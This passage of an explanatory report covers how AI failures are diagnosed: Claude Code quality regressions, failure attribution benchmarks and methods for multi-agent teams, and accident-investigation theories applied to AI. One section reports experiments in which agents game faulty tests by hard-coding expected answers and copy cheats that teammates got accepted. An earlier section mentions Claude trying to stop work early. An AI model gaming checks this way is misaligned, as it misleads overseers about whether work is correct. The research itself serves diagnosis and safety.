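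Cherny suggested another possible cause in *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about the complaint. Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. The switch fits the dates better, although Anthropic's April account does not list it as a cause. Cherny also said that hiding the reasoning had changed only the display.

Two users in the thread had in effect tested whether adaptive thinking was the cause, with opposite results. One found that switching it off and raising the effort restored the earlier quality. The other, who had written the analysis, reported the same shallow reasoning with adaptive thinking off and effort at the maximum. If that report is accurate, the lower default effort can't explain that user's trouble either, because the user had overridden it.

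The logs are good evidence that Claude's behaviour in these projects changed, but weaker evidence that Claude had become worse, because the work changed too. The user ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to more than ten in early March. Recorded requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. According to the analysis, failed attempts by a weaker model caused much of this increase, but a deliberate expansion also contributed. One commenter suggested that so many agents working at once had left the code in a state that no model could handle well.

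The baseline is also small. In the good period, 72 edits made up 6.2 percent of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with roughly 14,900 in the last period. Files read per edit fell from 21.8 in one week of the good period to 6.3 in the next, so the measure varies a lot even when the user is satisfied. A script that caught Claude trying to stop work early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the earlier zero is not very informative because the user wrote the script in response to such behaviour.

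Many users believed that Anthropic was saving computing power by making Claude reason less at busy times. The analysis found the opposite pattern after 8 March, when estimated reasoning was about 18 percent shorter in off-peak hours than in working hours. The analysis still presents the large differences between individual hours as a sign of rationing, although the figure for the most extreme hour is based on only 13 passages.

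Anthropic has denied intentionally degrading its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes the company as saying that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. This strain gives Anthropic a motive to save computing power but is not evidence that it secretly did so. The analysis includes a request for Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens in each response, which would let outsiders check.

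Other outside measurements do not establish how large the decline was. Nolan cites the security company TrustedSec, which measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code. He also cites Veracode's tests, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52 percent of tasks and the much older Opus 4.1 in 51 percent. Veracode's figures compare models rather than dates, and they cover only security flaws.

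### What found the faults

Engineers relied heavily on examples from users to find the causes in both periods. A Thai word in an English answer is hard to dismiss as normal variation, and Anthropic reversed the change that caused it after eight days. The routing error, which only made some answers worse, lasted a month before the repair began. Once engineers had found the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5, they recognised similar symptoms in users' reports about Opus 3 and reversed the change there too. They never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change anyway, which was sensible because doing so had little downside.

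Anthropic's privacy rules limited how many examples the engineers could see. The rules restrict access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often cannot look at the exchange in which a fault appeared. Submitted conversations are also an uneven sample, because users report only the problems they notice. Anthropic has promised tools for investigating reports without weakening users' privacy protections.

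For the compiler fault, engineers used a minimal reproduction, a short program containing only what is needed to trigger the fault. The compiler's developers could run it themselves without needing anyone's conversation. This was possible only because the fault lay in an operation with a known right answer, so the same method can't show that Claude has become slightly less thoughtful.

Engineers found the effect of the length limit through ablation, which here meant removing lines from the system prompt and running evaluations on the result. This takes far less computation than the retraining that GPT-4o would have needed, though either approach can miss the effects of combinations. When many evaluations are run, one may well show a 3 percent drop by chance, but chance is less likely here because both models showed the drop on the same evaluation. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found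 instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic had removed the limit. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which differ from the deleted line, so this may have been a separate instruction.

Anthropic also tested whether AI could have caught the caching bug before release by giving its automated code reviewer the changes that introduced it and the other code needed to understand them. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The extra code mattered because the bug arose from the interaction between Claude Code, the API and the handling of reasoning, so the change could look correct to a reviewer who saw only one of them. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, also attributed the fault to the software around the models. The test result is encouraging, but it is a single case in which the engineers already knew there was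 a bug, and Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

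## Teams of AI agents: which step caused the failure

Anthropic's engineers eventually traced the lost reasoning in Claude Code to one change in the program around the model. When several language models work on a task together, the fault may instead be a sentence that one of them wrote and the others relied on for dozens of steps.

### How a team works and what its trace records

An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly and connects to tools. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens in each round. The agent receives an observation, such as a message or a web page, and looks up relevant notes in its memory. It reasons about the situation, plans what to do, and acts through a tool such as a web browser. It then stores the result for the next round.

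Written instructions give each agent in a team its role. Magentic-One, which several researchers have studied, has five agents. The orchestrator plans the work and gives tasks to the others, which include one that browses the web and one that reads files. The agents exchange ordinary text, so they can pass on a false statement as easily as a true one. Qi and colleagues note that one invented fact, misrouted message or wrong tool call can spread through several rounds and make the origin of the failure hard to find.

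The trace of a run is a numbered list of steps, with one agent acting at each. A sparse trace contains only what each agent wrote. A full trace also contains the instructions and messages each agent had received by that step, its exchanges with tools, and the team's configuration.

In this invented run, a user asks for a good restaurant within a five-minute walk of a museum:

| Step | Agent | What happens |
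|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks agent A for nearby restaurants and their walking times |
| 2 | A | Opens a page that gives 14 minutes, and writes "4 minutes" |
| 3 | Planner | Asks A for the best-reviewed restaurant within five minutes |
| 4 | A | Picks the restaurant with the wrong walking time |
| 5 | B | Has the job of checking the choice against the sources, but approves it |
| 6 | Planner | Recommends the restaurant to the user |

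The symptom appears at step 6, when the planner passes on what it has received.

### Two definitions that can disagree

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it a formal definition. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone and let the later ones change accordingly. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. If it succeeds, the mistake was a decisive error. A run may have several, so the definition picks the earliest:

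t* = min { t : Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

This is the counterfactual test, applied to one step at a time, with a rule for choosing among the steps that pass.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the point where failure becomes inevitable:

t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

The definitions identify different steps in the restaurant example. Correcting either A's reading at step 2 or B's check at step 5 would have prevented the failure, so the earliest-correction definition identifies step 2. The no-recovery definition identifies step 5, because the failure became inevitable only when B, the last agent that could have caught the error, missed it.

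Both answers are useful. An engineer should look at step 2 to reduce misread pages and at step 5 to build a checker that catches other agents' mistakes.

Each definition is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If every later action becomes correct, the first mistake in any run counts as decisive, however trivial. If only the actions that depended on the mistake change, a later, independent mistake can still ruin the run.

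The no-recovery definition is very strict if taken literally, because language models choose their words partly at random and a run that is going badly can nearly always recover by luck. Chen and colleagues also write that responsibility moves to a later agent only if that agent had the job of catching the error, but their formula doesn't include roles. If nobody had asked B to check anything, the formula would still pick step 5, while their written explanation suggests step 2.

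### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. It includes 126 short runs of up to ten steps, each from a team that a program assembled for one question. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps. The teams had to answer questions that required searching the web, using tools and reasoning over several steps.

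Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. They were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own labels and settled those cases by discussion.

The researchers had the model GPT-4o look for the same agents and steps in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was the most accurate way to name the agent, at 53.5 percent, while reading one step at a time was the most accurate way to name the step, at only 14.2 percent. When GPT-4o read a short log all at once, it named the right step about 13 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a random guess. On the longest logs, every method's accuracy at naming the step was close to zero.

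These figures describe a model from 2024. Even then, the answers were more useful in aggregate than individually. All three methods correctly identified the web browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in Magentic-One, so developers could have used the results to decide which agent to improve first.

### Scores in 2026

Later methods do much better on the same logs. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) both use a language model to map how information passed between steps and then identify the cause. An older method, FAMAS, replays the task many times and compares the runs statistically. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested recent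 models with a plain prompt.

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One logs | Step, Magentic-One logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| EMFA (Liao and colleagues) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 50.0% |
| CHIEF (Wang and colleagues) | 77.6% | 29.3% | 52.0% |
| FAMAS | 62.1% | 41.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 78.6% | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 67.9% | 35.7% | 52.4% |

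The rows are not strictly comparable. CHIEF and FAMAS received the right answer to the original question, which an investigator may not have. Without it, CHIEF's score on the short logs falls to 45.6 percent. The plain-prompt scores on Magentic-One logs are all multiples of 1/28, which implies that the test used only 28 logs. A single log would then change the score by 3.6 points.

Even so, a recent model with a plain prompt now does about as well as an elaborate method. EMFA got its result with GPT-4o, so such a method might do better still with a newer model. Every method in the table misses the exact step in more than half of the Magentic-One logs.

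### How much a full trace helps

Who&When includes the agents' outputs but not their inputs. If the web browsing agent fails to apply a five-minute limit, it may have overlooked the limit, or the orchestrator may never have passed it on. The agent's output could look the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the cause from outputs alone in at least 21 percent of the Who&When failures.

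They therefore collected 220 new failures with full traces, from Magentic-One, a system that assembles teams automatically, and a programming agent. For comparison, they hid parts of the traces from the same attribution method:

| What the method could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the team's configuration | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
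| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Only the available information changed, so this is strong evidence that fuller records help, particularly in finding the exact step. Letting the method rerun the system from suspect steps helped less, raising step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent.

Full traces do little to make early errors easier to find. Most decisive errors in Magentic-One happen early, when the orchestrator plans the work, but the attribution method found only 8 percent of the decisive errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52 percent of those in the last third. A bad plan can look reasonable until the agents have followed it for many steps, whereas a late error tends to produce an obvious contradiction soon afterwards.

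### Following an error through a causal graph

CHIEF, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, turns a log into a graph whose links show which steps influenced which. A language model does almost all of the work. Applied to the restaurant example, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The model divides the log into subtasks, here listing restaurants, choosing one, checking the choice and answering the user. It has two solved examples of similar tasks as a guide, and it revises the division until it matches the log.
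2. For each agent in each subtask, the model summarises what the agent observed, thought and did, and what resulted.
3. It links the subtasks, the agents and the individual steps. A link between two steps records which output the later one used, so "4 minutes" connects step 2 to step 4.
4. It writes a check for each subtask, with a goal, preconditions, key evidence and criteria for success. For the list of restaurants, one criterion might be that every walking time matches its source.
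5. Working back from the last subtask, it marks those that fail their checks, then the suspect agents within them, then the suspect steps. Here it might mark steps 2, 4, 5 and 6.
6. It asks whether each marked step started from good information. Steps 4 and 6 used a number that was already wrong. Step 2 started from a correct page and produced a wrong number, so the model selects step 2.

The last stage has two further rules. An error that a later step corrected doesn't count. If the team gets stuck in a loop, the planner is responsible if it keeps repeating the same instruction despite errors, but if the planner tries new approaches and the same agent fails at each one, that agent is responsible.

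Each part of the method seems to depend on the others. On the Magentic-One logs, the graph alone raised step accuracy from 5.2 to 19.0 percent but lowered agent accuracy from 50.0 to 37.9 percent. Adding either the checks or the final screening to the graph raised step accuracy to 22.4 percent, and adding both raised it to 29.3 percent. CHIEF used about 55,000 tokens per log, roughly an eighth of what FAMAS used.

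The checks take the place of the specifications that model-based diagnosis requires. But a language model generates them, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in the graph or the checks can lead to a wrong verdict. The model also predicts what a correction would have changed, and nobody reruns the task to test that prediction. The solved examples come from the same two collections of questions as the benchmark, although never from the question being tested. An investigator facing a new kind of task may have no such examples.

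### What models represent but do not report

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model might contain information about the failing step even when its answer is wrong. They used seven small open models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. They took each model's activations at the end of every step in a log and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish the labelled failing step from the others. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the probe found the failing step in 47.6 percent of the short logs, compared with 14.3 percent for the best prompt.

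The researchers then tried to make the models use this information. Language models contain attention heads, parts that determine how strongly the model draws on each earlier word. Some heads tended to concentrate on the failing step, and others had a large influence on the answer. Zheng and colleagues used a technique they call grafting, which takes the step that the first group concentrates on most and adjusts the second group to make the model more likely to name that step. This raised Qwen's score to 30.2 percent. Grafting was better at finding the failing step than all three prompts, with every model and on both sets of logs.

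Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", which may overstate it. Unlike the prompted model, the probe learned from labelled failures, so part of its advantage could come from learning what labelled steps tend to look like. Grafting is better evidence because it starts from what the model's own heads attend to, but the researchers also used labelled examples to choose those heads. The gap may be smaller in large models, since GPT-5.6 Terra with a plain prompt did better on the short logs than any of the probes.

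### Ordinary software faults around the agents

A step number describes the cause poorly if the fault is in the software that connects the agents to their tools. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 problem reports and code changes from 40 widely used agent projects for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They sampled 385 faults and examined each by hand to record its type, symptoms and root cause.

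The most common root cause was mismatched data formats, which accounted for 28.0 percent of the faults. For example, a language model might write a date in words when the next program accepts only numbers. Another 21.9 percent came from dependency drift, in which software that the project relies on changes and is no longer compatible with it. Many of the faults therefore arose where ordinary programs with fixed rules had to handle a model's flexible output.

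Shah and colleagues also looked for causes and symptoms that regularly occurred together. Failed logins, for example, often occurred with code that mishandled expired credentials. The researchers concluded that weak error handling and limited logging often hide the cause of a failure, which makes simple mistakes hard to diagnose.

Suppose a flight search tool's credentials expire and the tool returns an empty list instead of an error message. The agent tells the user there are no flights. In the trace, the agent appears to have drawn a false conclusion, so an investigator looking for the responsible agent will blame it. An error message from the tool would have revealed the cause immediately.

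The sample came from closed reports and accepted code changes, so the percentages describe faults that developers had found and fixed. Causes that weak logging hid completely would be missing. In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8 percent said the categories covered the faults they had met, but some wanted more on coordination between agents and on how well developers can observe agents.

### Can the labels be trusted?

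An accuracy score is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it, and people disagree about which steps to label. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps that had contributed to failures. Of the steps marked by at least one person, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. Agreement was higher in the work of Chen and colleagues, where each labeller had to choose one step. Their first labels scored 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

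*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls the task "inherently ambiguous" and keeps only the 86 runs on which at least two of three labellers chose the same step. This filtering makes the labels more consistent but removes the hardest cases from the test.

Researchers can insert a known error into a successful run, so that no one has to judge which step caused the failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures made this way. Its makers kept only runs in which the inserted error turned success into failure, so each label marks a decisive error.

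But inserted errors can be easy to recognise, as Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. They gave a simple word-based classifier the agent's reasoning from one step at a time, so it could not compare that step with the rest of the run. It still found the error in 95 percent of runs from one system and 100 percent from another. The second system's logs also happened to contain no reasoning after the inserted error. Models trained on those logs scored almost 100 percent. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models not trained on the logs lost at most 9.

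A similar check would help interpret the best score on another benchmark, TracerTraj. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model that finds 81 percent of the agents responsible for failures and 63 percent of the steps that caused them.

Some failures have no decisive step. If the restaurant's phone number had also been wrong, correcting either mistake alone would still have left a wrong answer. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) redefines the decisive step as the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. It measures partial success by how close the answer is in meaning to the right one. An answer can be close in meaning and still be useless, such as a phone number with one wrong digit.

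### Measuring where the chance of success was lost

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested labels by restarting agents from the middle of failed runs. They worked with single agents that repair software, a task where it is easy to check whether each new attempt succeeds. If 12 of 20 restarts from a given step succeed, the chance of success at that point is about 0.6. The fall in this chance from one step to the next shows how much harm that step did.

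Two invented runs illustrate what such measurements can reveal:

| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gradual loss | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the run with a sudden loss, step 3 accounts for 0.45 of the 0.60 loss, or three quarters. In the other run, no step accounts for more than a quarter, so naming one as the cause would be misleading. Shen and colleagues call a run a "cliff" if one step accounts for at least half of the loss, and "erosion" otherwise.

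They measured 47 failed runs of one agent in this way, using 15,576 restarts. Four language models acted as judges and read the same runs to find the first mistake. Of the 162 steps they labelled, 107 showed no measured fall in the chance of success, and only seven were the step with the largest fall. About two thirds of the labels belonged to runs that had failed gradually. The judges also disagreed with one another, and the two newest reported mistakes in eight of ten runs that had succeeded. (A successful run can contain a mistake that the agent later corrects, but that mistake did not cause a failure.)

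A human labeller did only somewhat better. The chance of success did not fall at five of the ten human-labelled steps the researchers tested.

The labelled steps may still have contained mistakes despite these results. The measurement compares an action with what the same agent usually does at that point. If the agent misreads a certain file nine times out of ten, its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, and another misreading barely lowers it. Zhang and colleagues' definition compares the action with a correct one, so it could still count the misreading as decisive. The researchers also restarted the agent at least 16 times on each side of a labelled step, but with so few attempts, noise can easily hide a real fall of 0.1 in the chance of success.

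The measurements were still useful for choosing where to restart the agent. Restarting at the point they indicated raised its expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the point a judge labelled slightly lowered it. The method needs hundreds of restarts per failure and an environment that can be restored exactly. The researchers could restore it for 74 percent of the runs they tried to reconstruct.

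### Cheating that spreads by example

All of these methods look for a cause within one run, but agents can also pick up a fault from work that other agents left behind. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Under the instructions, the agent was not allowed to write code specially for the tests and had to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote special code to pass the faulty test, such as code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected wrong answer.

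Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who could see an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose file contained only honest work.

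Even without an example, 33 percent of the team members cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and did not receive the sentence.

An accepted cheat may encourage copying because it looks like permission, or because it shows agents a method that works. Evidence supports both explanations. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating even though it gave no method, and adding that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. But in another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

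The effect differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, while all the OpenAI models that Vaid tested copied cheats. The experiments covered only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. The experiments that changed only the shared file are better evidence of copying than the comparison between neighbours, because something else in a network could have encouraged both neighbours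 to cheat.

An honest agent's warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. With the warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82 percent copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.

An investigator who examined one of the copying agents could easily miss the cause. The agent broke a clear rule, so its own step would look decisive. The same model, rerun alone on the same problem, would usually behave well, and the failure would look like chance. The rerun has to include the shared file, just as a test of an adaptive controller has to include the feedback loop.

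Inspecting the model's weights would not help either, because the agents that cheated and the agents that did not had the same weights. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent, so most of the effect depended on the earlier conversation rather than the notes.

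## How accidents involving AI can be investigated

Vaid could show what made agents cheat by running the same problem with and without the shared file. After an accident, investigators have only one event and whatever records survive. Their conclusions also depend on what they count as a cause.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician does the wrong thing even though no component seems to have failed by itself. Suppose the technician therefore sets the pressure in a pipe too high, and the pipe bursts.

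### Three ways to look for a cause

In root-cause analysis, investigators work back from the accident, asking why each event happened until they reach a fault that someone can correct. Suppose a pipe burst because the pressure was too high. The pressure was too high because the procedure an AI assistant found was out of date, and the assistant found it because nobody had the job of removing old files. The organization can correct that fault by giving someone the job.

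Asking "why" repeatedly is quick and leads to a repair, but each "why" has several answers. Asking why the technician didn't check the date leads to the technician's training, while asking why the model didn't mention the date leads to the model's instructions. A fault tree keeps these branches, with the accident at the top and the conditions for it below, joined by AND if all of them are needed and by OR if any one is enough. Here the tree would join three conditions by AND: the old file is in the archive, the model presents it as current, and the technician doesn't check. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites work by Mylius, who used language models to suggest causes for such trees from incident reports.

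Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that treats an accident as a failure of control over a system. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies lessons from this tradition to AI. An investigator begins with a constraint that the system should have enforced, such as "technicians work only from current procedures", then maps everyone and everything that helps enforce it, from the software to the managers and the regulator. The investigator asks what each of these controllers was responsible for, what it did, what feedback it received, and what picture of the situation it acted on. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, stopped too soon, or continued too long.

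In the example, the engineers may have had no way to tell the assistant's developers that they had revised a procedure. The feedback at Three Mile Island had a fault of this kind, because an indicator light showed the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position.

Leveson's method suits learned components because people only have to state what the whole system must not do, without specifying exactly what those components should output. But investigators need access to the organisations involved, and the method tends to produce a long list of weaknesses without ranking them.

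The third view rejects the search for a root cause. Cook calls naming one "fundamentally wrong" because an accident needs several contributors and none is sufficient alone. In Cook's view, people name a root cause to satisfy a social need to blame something specific. The choice looks natural in hindsight because warning signs seem more obvious to people who know the outcome than they were at the time. Perrow's theory also supports this view, because saying that operators should have understood how the parts were interacting explains little if they could not have done so.

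| Approach | What it would ask about the burst pipe | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Root-cause analysis | Which fault started the chain, and who can correct it? | One fault and one repair |
| Leveson's method | What was supposed to keep technicians on current procedures, and why did it fail? | Changes to duties, feedback and design in several places |
| Cook and Perrow | What did the technician know at the time, and how did this work usually go right? | A list of contributors, none singled out |

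Cook's rule that accidents require several failures is too general for systems with few defences. In the circuit of multipliers and adders, one broken adder was enough to explain all the observed outputs. His warning that knowing the outcome biases reviewers is better supported, and it applies to software as well as people. In a study by Shen and colleagues, some of the language models that judged agents' runs reported mistakes even in runs that had succeeded. Investigators could guard against this by mixing the failed run with successful ones and hiding the outcomes from reviewers.

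### Repair and accountability without a single cause

If investigators say only that a system was complex and don't name a cause, the system could be harder to repair because engineers won't know what to fix. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the National Transportation Safety Board's work on the causes of crashes with part of the great improvement in air safety.

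Attributing a failure to "a complex interaction" could weaken accountability, because the phrase can hide the decisions people made. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, makes this argument about the phrase "autonomous behavior", which can appear to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible. If an agent deletes a company's live system, people chose its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

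Investigators who reject the idea of a single cause can still list every contributing cause and recommend a fix for each. The NTSB named one probable cause for the Tempe crash but addressed recommendations to four organisations. Responsibility can also rest on duties. A developer who gave an agent needless permission to delete files is responsible for that decision even if the accident also required other failures.

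Naming one cause can reduce accountability. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The people who designed the operator's job may then escape scrutiny.

This reply is weaker when money is short and someone must choose which repair to make first, or when a court must decide whether one company's defect caused an injury. In both cases, investigators need to list the contributing factors and state, for each one, what would probably have happened without it, how good the evidence is, and who could have changed it.

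### Are some accidents inevitable?

Perrow argued that any system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will eventually have an accident that its operators cannot understand in time. He called these "normal accidents". Reorganising does not remove the problem because, as Williams and Yampolskiy summarise the argument, decentralising an organisation loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it does the reverse.

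The main counter-evidence comes from high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for long periods without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy list traits these organisations share, including redundancy, constant training (often in simulators) and a culture of watching for trouble. The organisations seem to avoid Perrow's dilemma by centralising their goals and culture while leaving decisions to the people on site.

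Major accidents are rare, so a record without one is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of a major accident is p each year, the chance of none in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a 1-in-50 chance each year has a 45 percent chance of going 40 years without one.

The same formula shows why "inevitable" may not matter much in practice:

| Chance of an accident per system per year | One system, 40 years | 100 systems, 40 years |
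|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 98% |

Every system in the table would eventually have an accident if it ran forever, but one plant with a 1-in-1,000 risk will probably close before that happens. Williams and Yampolskiy cite a 2009 attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories, which makes the same point about time. The last column matters more for AI, because companies can run many copies of one system. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but copies that share a fault may fail together, as Microsoft's gateway servers did.

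Shrivastava and colleagues also use practical drift, in which everyday work slowly departs from written procedure because shortcuts save time. The departures do no harm while the parts of the organisation can work separately. Then an emergency forces them to work closely together, and people find their habits no longer fit. On this account, a high-reliability organisation resists drift for a time, and Perrow's theory describes what happens if it stops.

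This makes the theories compatible but hard to test. If a safe organisation has an accident, its defenders can say it had already stopped being highly reliable. If a supposedly dangerous system runs safely, Perrow's defenders can say it hasn't run long enough to fail, or that it was less complex than it seemed.

Perrow's terms, coupling and complexity, are also hard to apply because they have no unit of measurement. Williams and Yampolskiy call the level of coupling "nebulous" and judgements of complexity ultimately subjective, since a process that baffles a beginner may look simple to an experienced operator. The level of coupling can also change during an accident. At Three Mile Island, the trouble spread within seconds, but the crew then had time to act.

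### How Maas applies the theory to AI

Maas argues that AI systems meet all of Perrow's conditions for normal accidents and may be even more prone to them than nuclear power or aviation. Many are opaque, so after a failure it is unclear whether the cause was a sensor, the training data, a hostile input or something else. Many also act too fast for a person to step in.

Operators of older technologies learn from near misses. Opacity can also make this harder with AI, because operators may not know what a near miss looks like and so may get little warning before a serious failure.

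According to Maas, safety features can add danger because each monitor or automatic cut-off is another part that can fail or react unexpectedly. Two cases support this. Microsoft's automatic redirection spread the overload from server to server, and Waymo's precautionary requests for confirmation left cars stuck in the road. People may also trust a safety system too much. Maas mentions the Patriot air defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and warns that operators can approve a machine's wrong requests out of habit.

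Maas allows for exceptions. When slow human institutions act on an AI system's output, as in criminal sentencing, people may have time to notice errors. In medicine and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety, which encourages them to share lessons. Neither protection works well in war or other competitive settings, where speed gives an advantage and nobody wants to reveal their failures.

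The argument is plausible, but without accident rates it doesn't establish that AI is more dangerous in this respect than nuclear power. The remedies, which Maas describes as largely speculative, include looser coupling, limits on speed and autonomy, and a variety of AI designs so that one fault cannot affect them all. The paper is most useful to an investigator as a source of questions, such as whether a safety feature helped cause the accident and whether the person in charge had a real chance to refuse.

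### Can ratings guide an investigator?

Williams and Yampolskiy turn the theory into a scoring scheme. The user chooses a target that the AI controls, such as a robot's movement, and rates the coupling around it and the complexity of its interactions. They announce a scale of 1 to 5 for both ratings, but their table has only three levels of each:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
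|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium risk | High risk | Catastrophic risk |
| Medium | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

A similar table gives the likely damage and who might suffer it, from operators to future generations, based on the energy in the system and how poorly people understand the technology. The user also records how quickly the AI's output takes effect, how observable the system is, how often a person looks at it, and how easily someone can correct a failure. Further scales from 0 to 3 rate the AI itself, including its autonomy and its potential to escape confinement.

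The coupling and complexity ratings are too unstable to support a finding. If an investigator rates a system 2 for coupling and 4 for complexity, the risk could be low, medium or high, because the scheme does not specify whether 2 means low or medium, or whether 4 means moderate or complex. Two investigators who differ by one level on both scales can also reach very different risk levels. From the middle of the table, one level up on both scales is catastrophic risk, and one level down on both is low risk.

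If the risk is medium or higher, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend reducing complexity and adding centralised control around the AI. But they also say that centralisation tightens coupling, which can cancel the benefit. In their table, going down one level of complexity and up one level of coupling always leaves the risk unchanged.

Some scores in their own examples are odd. They rate the potential damage from the life support controlled by HAL-9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as low, although they put the worst case at four lives and $10 billion. They give Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to produce hate speech, 2 out of 5 for how easily its operators could correct a failure. Yet they write that switching it off had no practical downside, which by their definition should mean a high score.

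HAL also shows how hindsight affects the ratings. Its escape potential is 2 when scored with knowledge of the story, but 0 when scored as the crew would have seen it beforehand. An investigator always scores after the event, and would have to work out what people could reasonably have known before it.

Williams and Yampolskiy intended the scheme mainly for assessing systems before they fail, so applying it after an accident partly tests a use they did not have in mind. Their questions about delay, observability, attention and correction are still worth asking then, because investigators can answer them from records. For example, the Tempe investigators could measure how long the operator looked away. It is better to ask how many seconds the operator had than to rate how tightly coupled the car was on a scale of 1 to 5.

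### The evidence an investigation needs

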